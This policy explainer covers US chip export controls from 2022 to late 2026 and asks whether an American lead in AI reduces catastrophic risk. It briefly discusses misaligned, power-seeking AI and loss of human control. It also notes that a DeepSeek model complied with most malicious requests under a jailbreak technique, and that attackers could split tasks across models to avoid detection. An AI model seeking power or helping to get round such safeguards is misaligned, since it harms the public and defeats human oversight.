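# Chip Export Controls and Whether a US Lead in AI Reduces Catastrophic Risk

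## What are chip export controls meant to achieve?

Chip export controls are government rules on which advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell abroad, and to whom. The United States has applied them broadly to China since October 2022 through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export rules. The chips are the processors that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The immediate purpose of the controls is to leave Chinese developers with less processing power than they would otherwise buy.

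Supporters often defend chip export controls on military or commercial grounds. Some also argue that the most advanced AI could be dangerous, so the world is safer if a country that takes the danger seriously builds it first, with enough of a lead to be careful. This argument depends on several separate claims about chips, models and governments, which are hard to follow without knowing roughly how developers make AI models and where the chips come from.

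### Compute, training and weights

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, the computer passes large amounts of data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. After training, the developer can run the model for its customers, often as many copies at once, and so can anyone else who obtains the weights and has enough chips.

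Training and running an AI model both use processing power, which the field calls compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. It lists the other ingredients as data, algorithms (the instructions that set how the network learns) and skilled people. A country short of chips has trouble training a large model or running many copies of any model it already has. Stealing a model's weights would let it skip the training, but it would still need chips to use the model widely.

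According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research institute that tracks the industry, Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time.) Chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 percent of all spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown.

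Because chips differ in power, researchers often count compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure covers only theoretical peak performance, and memory, networking and software also affect how much useful work a chip does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

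### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share because they can be copied without depriving anyone else of them. A training method can reach another country through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs. A chip, however, is a physical object that can be in only one data centre at a time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference. Governments can deny people access to hardware, measure how much of it a buyer has, and detect large installations, which need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Most importantly, very few companies can make the chips.

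Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of AI chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, including those that Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features of a chip onto silicon, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them.

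Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI reports that HBM is the chip's most expensive component and was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Three firms supply most of it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent.

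The wider market for chipmaking equipment has more suppliers, but they are concentrated in a few friendly countries. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, attributes 89 percent of the value added in that market to the United States, Europe and Japan. This matters because the controls keep finished chips from Chinese buyers and also keep machines and components from Chinese factories that might produce a substitute. Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation for much of the second set of restrictions, and American Action Forum notes that allied rules have usually been looser than American ones.

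Cutting off the supply of chips takes effect gradually, because the chips already in a country keep working but become outdated. For designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A buyer that loses access to new generations can therefore expect to fall behind over several years.

Controls on chip exports also leave a gap, because a developer can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent nearly all of the chips they use from cloud companies. A Chinese developer can try to do the same with a data centre in a third country, which would give it the chips' processing power without the chips entering China.

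### Who leads in chips and in models

The United States has far more compute than China, although the size of the advantage depends on how it is counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records, published in October 2026, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That ratio is roughly seven to one. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that focuses on AI risk, puts it at about sixteen to one. Smuggled chips are one reason the figures are so uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about a third of all Chinese compute, but its ownership database leaves them out.

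American Action Forum gives US firms 96 percent of global compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025. But the underlying data group chips by the company that designed them, so an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre counts as American. The figure is good evidence that the world depends on American designs, but little evidence of who has the chips.

The United States also leads in models, but by much less. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. 80,000 Hours later put the gap at six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026,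 reports an estimate that it could grow to nine. The same article reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had changed its method in the preceding weeks, however, and a gap in points does not convert directly into months.

A seven- or sixteenfold advantage in compute comes with a lead of only about half a year, partly because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A large multiple of chips is therefore enough for only a few steps. Followers can also learn from the leader.

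### Military, economic and safety aims

Supporters of chip controls want different things from them, and the phrase "winning the race", which is also the title of the White House's AI plan, can refer to several different goals.

When BIS introduced the broad controls in 2022, it mainly cited military uses: weapons of mass destruction, autonomous systems, and faster and more accurate planning and decision-making. It also cited human rights abuses. The military aim is met if China's armed forces have worse tools than they would have had without the controls. Frontier models are only some of those tools, and Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised military AI may need so little compute that controls on compute would miss it.

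The economic aim is for American companies to earn more from AI than Chinese companies and to hold more of the world market. Withholding chips furthers this aim by handicapping the Chinese firms that compete with American developers, but it also works against it by reducing American chip companies' sales, adding to their compliance costs and possibly letting their rivals take foreign markets.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large loss of life or of a lasting loss of human control. Reducing it is a different kind of goal from the military and economic aims, because an accident with an American model counts as much as one with a Chinese model. Suppose the controls gave the United States an extra year, and it used the year to put more powerful models into weapons and consumer products as fast as it could. That would serve the military and economic aims well, but it might not reduce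 the risk of catastrophe at all.

The aims also differ in how long an advantage has to last. According to American Action Forum, a Western committee's restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War delayed the bloc from acquiring the technology but did not prevent it. A delay is a second-best result for an army or an industry that wants lasting superiority, but it could be enough for safety if someone uses the time to solve the problems that make the technology dangerous.

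Catastrophes involving AI fall broadly into three kinds, and chip controls can push them in different directions.

- **Misuse** is deliberate mass harm by people with AI's help, for instance by making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. If a shortage of chips delays those models, dangerous abilities probably reach the general public later.
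- **Loss of control** means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. A distant rival may make the leader more willing to test and wait. Equally, a leader that expects its advantage to fade may hurry to make the most of it.
- **War** between states needs no malfunction and no terrorist. A government that believes a rival is denying it a decisive technology has a new grievance, and nearly all of the chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

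A policy could therefore reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of war, so any assessment of its overall effect has to include both.

### The safety argument in six claims

Put in full, the argument that chip controls make the world safer runs as follows:

1. Compute determines how capable a country's AI models are.
2. The controls reduce the compute available to China.
3. The shortage of compute widens the American lead in models.
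4. The lead survives theft of weights and copying of models.
5. American developers and the US government use the lead for safety.
6. The pursuit of the lead does not add more danger than it removes.

The case for a net benefit requires each of these claims to hold to some degree, and the following sections examine them in turn. Even the claim about compute, which has the most research behind it, needs qualifying. General performance improves predictably as developers apply more compute, but Sastry and colleagues say that compute alone does not determine capability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to better selection of training data. However, Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and catching up with an older model on some tests is easier than reaching the frontier first.

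If several of the argument's claims are only partly true, the expected benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five claims holds at 80 percent strength. Multiplying them leaves 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the benefit the argument promises. If the United States used none of its lead for safety, the benefit would be zero however scarce chips became in China. Any added danger, such as a higher chance of war, must then be subtracted, so the total can be negative even if all five claims are fully true.

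The claims also depend on one another. Stricter controls should leave China with fewer chips, but they also give it more reason to steal weights and to be hostile. Copying could also undo much of the controls' effect. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models, now six to seven months behind, would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their developers could not follow American work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known recent case for the safety argument. He has called for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", AI development, and his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that democracies should stay as far ahead of autocracies as they can, because a wide lead would give them the "breathing room" to slow down. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from their difficulties, so the argument should be examined closely, though not dismissed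 for that reason.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, questions whether the United States would use a lead over China to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter controls would put the country further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead would be enough. A handful of conversations is thin evidence about a government. Still, if nobody can name a sufficient lead, "get ahead first" can be a reason to put off caution however large the lead is. Qian expects this to happen unless Americans deal with their underlying fear of losing to China.

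## What do the US rules restrict?

A company that wants to send a restricted chip to China has to apply to BIS for a licence, and its chances depend on which review policy BIS applies. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application, so the licence requirement works as a ban. Under "case-by-case" review the decision can go either way, and under a "presumption of approval" the applicant can expect to succeed. The US government can therefore loosen or tighten the controls considerably by changing the review policy, without changing which chips are on the list.

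The rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. BIS's foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and BIS uses it to claim jurisdiction over the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS also keeps a blacklist called the Entity List. Companies on it need a licence even for products that others can buy freely.

### How the rules measure a chip

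The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). An exporter calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Many chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the formula gives the same result at either length. When the results differ, the exporter must use the highest, according to the official note that the trade-services firm Gomsa (2026) reprints. The note also excludes the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

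Nvidia's H100 has a peak 8-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

The National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for the H200, a later Nvidia chip with the same processing speed but more and faster memory. TPP does not measure memory, although faster memory makes a chip considerably better at running large models.

### Chips, tools and memory, 2022 to 2024

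The first broad rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). In a later press release, BIS said the purpose was to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

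The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which met the TPP threshold but had slower connections than the rule covered. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 was restricted, and it added lower thresholds for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area of silicon. BIS also extended the rules to more countries and added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List. Factories abroad then needed a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

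The 2023 rule also required a licence for chips going to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS meant to stop Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Three years later, a dispute arose over whether the phrase also covers renting them.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a Chinese factory needs to make a competitive AI chip even if it can make the processor itself. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the package as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. The safety argument requires a similar delay, although BIS justified the package on national security grounds. The package also added two foreign direct product rules and revised the definition of an "advanced"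 chip used in the controls on Chinese factories. For processors, the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains, the definition covers production technology of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, as well as any chip with non-planar transistors.

### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The narrower one, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerned the factories that make and package chips for other companies. It set a presumption that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. Factories had reason to check their customers more closely, because researchers had found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million processors from TSMC.

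The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, whereas earlier rules had concentrated on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. A buyer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and larger data centres could have applied for a special authorisation. The rule would also have controlled the weights of some AI models, as well as chips.

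It never took effect in practice. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS did not formally repeal it for another eighteen months. During that time, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

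### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 kept it below the 2023 thresholds, but its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was poor for training but good for running models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

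President Trump extended this approach to a much stronger chip on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 and similar chips still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if they meet these conditions:

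- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau do not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise supply American customers with similar or better chips.
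- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, including any who would use the chips remotely, and keeps out prohibited users such as blacklisted companies.

AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies under the performance limits, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's B200, a next-generation Blackwell chip, has a TPP of 36,000 and does not qualify. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that requiring chips to be on the American market already excludes designs made solely for export. Nvidia therefore could not qualify with another export-only design like the A800 or the H20.

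The volume cap is looser than it may appear, because it counts all past American purchases. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. The cap is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. If BIS licensed every type of chip that meets the conditions, the ceiling would be about 2.3 million.

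The testing condition also helps the government collect what is in effect a 25 percent tax on chips bound for China. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington cannot charge a fee on the chips as they leave. But a chip made in Taiwan must first come to an American laboratory for testing, which makes it an import, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses are exempt.

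In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once the chips are in China, their owner can pass them on or rent them to the armed forces, and CNAS thinks it unrealistic to expect a Chinese company to report customers against the wishes of the Communist Party. Morgan Lewis, which advises exporters, calls the same conditions rigorous. Both assessments can be right, because the conditions require a lot of paperwork from the seller before shipment but give BIS few ways to check what happens afterwards.

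The US has so far issued many licences under the policy, but few chips, if any, have been delivered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China, and Beijing had already discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. But the approvals came close to the maximum CNAS had calculated, so BIS does not seem to have used case-by-case review to keep volumes far below the cap.

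### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The January rule applied only to direct sales to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that applied to buy an H200 still faced a presumption of denial, but it could rent the same chip, or a better one, from a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia.

BIS acted against this practice with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it came into force on 19 November. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule prevents companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. *US Government Restricts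 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, takes that unusual remark as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It applies equally to companies from Macau and from the other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Dividing the threshold by the H100's TPP gives

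12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The National Law Review makes the same calculation for newer hardware. The table below shows its figures and how the rules treat direct sales of each chip to Chinese customers.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP | Direct sale to a user in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
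| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive each year without a licence, and it is low enough to cover many clusters far too small to train a frontier model. To stop operators from splitting a large cluster into small ones, BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. But a Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at each.

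The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, and BIS defines knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, and BIS presumes that a seller knows of such a use if the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers. The seller must therefore find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. The rule also covers a non-Chinese middleman that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company. It has no exemption for data centres that American companies operate abroad.

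The rule also covers chips already in place. Any data centre that was providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some of this business may continue.

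A second provision addresses physical smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from these countries. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. When reviewing licences for other buyers, BIS will consider factors such as how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to a separate article in The National Law Review (2026). The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to treat processors designed by little-known Chinese firms as unrestricted.

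The restrictions on renting have two notable gaps. First, data centres may serve Chinese companies without a licence if the exporter reports the arrangement and the chips only run commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network. This exemption excludes any system that generates text, images or software. Second, the rule covers exports and foreign data centres, so by its terms it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

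The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers and the control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. On 23 November, four days after the new rule took effect, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China.

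### Is renting out computing power an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, it is hard to say which of these has happened, because the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS used to say, in advice quoted by WilmerHale, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user.

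BIS now bases its authority on the hardware. For a new shipment, the licence covers the movement of the chips to the data centre, and the remote customers matter only because they determine how the data centre will use the chips. For chips already installed, BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves or sells them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". This reasoning looks sounder for new shipments, which cross a border, than for a data centre that signs a contract with a new customer.

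BIS also says that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban on a business that had appeared lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

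BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control access to chips through cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That support may be evidence that BIS lacks this authority, but it is not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. WilmerHale considers it still unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

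### Bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. That would settle much of the legal dispute in BIS's favour.

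Two other bills have better prospects, because congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking chips' location, is in the same package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December 2026. In early December Congress had not yet passed the package, so none of its provisions was law.

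The AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce the president's discretion over chip sales. As first introduced, it gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and let it block them by resolution. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. The later version goes further by banning the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. The bill would also write restrictions on remote access to advanced chips into statute, partly in language that the White House added.

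The MATCH Act concerns the chipmaking equipment that companies in allied countries sell to China. It would require the US to negotiate with its allies for a period, then impose American restrictions on their companies if the talks failed. An earlier draft would have banned foreign firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission.

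The administration helped draft parts of these bills but had not endorsed them as of early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. For now, that restriction depends on licensing policy, which this administration or a later one could change as quickly as the H200 policy changed.

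## Why might it be safer for the United States to reach advanced AI first?

People who argue that it would be safer for the United States to reach advanced AI first are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay with a chapter called "The free world must prevail". He expects superintelligence to work like billions of scientists and engineers who never rest, so the first country to have it could make decades of military progress in a few years.

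A lead in advanced AI could give a country what philosophers call a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks even a few months could be enough if AI systems quickly built better successors, a process called an intelligence explosion.

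In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 and thought it would take millions of chips to build. In his view, China's access to those chips would determine whether there were two AI superpowers or the United States and its allies had such systems alone, at least for a time. Aschenbrenner praises the export controls but is less sure that chips are decisive. He thinks China could probably obtain enough of them by spending more, and he worries more about electricity supply and stolen secrets. A reader could therefore accept his case for a US lead and still doubt that chip controls are the best way to get one.

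Supporters give four main reasons why an American lead would be safer, and each requires a different kind of lead and different behaviour by the United States.

### Time to slow down and test

Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is to make sure that a system much more capable than people will do what its developers intend. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to alignment research. He argues that developers with a two-year lead could use part of it for this, but that those with a two-month lead would not risk it.

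Amodei made the same calculation in an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He favors export controls because they widen the lead by slowing China, whereas developing faster at home uses up the time the lead is meant to provide. He added that the plan "may be futile". His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* combines chip controls with transparency laws for AI companies, and Quartz describes his proposals as a way to buy time rather than freeze progress.

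The current American lead of roughly seven months is too short for this plan, because a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter controls and measures against copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The plan also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down too, since the Americans could then pause without a lead.

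A lead over China also does not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei answers that one law can bind all of them, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. The plan therefore depends on legislation or an industry agreement as well as on chip controls, and on American developers using the time for safety. Anthropic argues that such laws are less likely in a close race because governments fear falling behind. Lobbying already appeals to this fear. For example, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that OpenAI has opposed some rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

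These two philosophers doubt that reaching advanced AI first makes anyone safer. A misaligned system that seeks power is dangerous whoever builds it. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. Testing also helps little if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a test goes badly.

Supporters can reply that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, so some of the time gained by slowing down early would be wasted. They can also argue that who builds the system matters because some developers are more careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around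 safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence about protection against misuse, but much weaker evidence about whether American developers could keep control of a superintelligent system, which is what the extra time is for.

### Keeping decisive power from an authoritarian state

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that AI-controlled robots would remove this limit and make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic makes a similar argument about surveillance, citing Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities. In testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the question is whether AI will serve governments restrained by elections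 and civil liberties or governments that have removed such restraints. Amodei says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

To reduce risk, a US lead must last at least until it no longer matters. Amodei suggests that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems will help build better ones. But extending the lead this way conflicts with the plan to use part of it for testing, because each month of testing lets the rival catch up. The United States could do both only if its lead were large or its rival had stopped gaining.

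The argument also assumes that Beijing would use superintelligence to dominate other countries or entrench its rule at home. Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Communist Party's intentions. He bases his argument on the Party's record, including mass detention in Xinjiang and the suppression of Hong Kong, and on how much the world would lose if he were right.

Critics worry just as much about whoever wins the race. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes Amodei as preferring all-powerful American-owned AI to all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse by whoever controls AGI as a separate catastrophic risk, and successful alignment does not prevent it, since an aligned system does what its controller wants. Obedient robots would let an American president or chief executive act without human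 cooperation, just as they would let a Chinese leader do so.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both recognise this danger. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone would find it hard to resist using such power, and he hopes that the American constitution will hold. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei wants democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button". The United States has a real advantage today because its courts, elections and journalists can at least try to stop an abuse. But these institutions depend on officials and soldiers who are willing to enforce the law, and AI could make such people unnecessary.

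Another objection is that the first country to reach AGI may not dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of small steps. A country at step 30 might overwhelm one at step 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at step 29. Rivals can also steal models or sabotage data centres to stay close, and military strength still depends partly on how many weapons a country can manufacture. An intelligence explosion could open a wider gap, but its speed would also make people more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. If this is right, both China and the United States would gain less from a slight lead than Aschenbrenner thinks.

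### Building defences before others have the same capability

Anthropic's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can independently find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to it. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

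A lead of months can be useful if it gives defenders enough time to find and fix security weaknesses. The leader must give defenders early access to its model and keep the model away from attackers. A rival could help attackers without being hostile, because users can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights it publishes.

Software is relatively easy to defend because its makers can fix it quickly and distribute the fix at almost no cost. Defence against an engineered pathogen might require a new vaccine, with trials to test it and factories to make it. Aschenbrenner is especially worried about North Korea, which according to the US government has a biological weapons programme but limited ability in genetic engineering. He fears superintelligence would supply the missing expertise. A six-month lead might not be enough time to prepare a defence.

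Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in computer security, nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more. A lead over China also does not protect Americans from people who misuse American models. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee in April, warns that a sophisticated attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice. He therefore recommends common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use, but he expects low trust to make them difficult.

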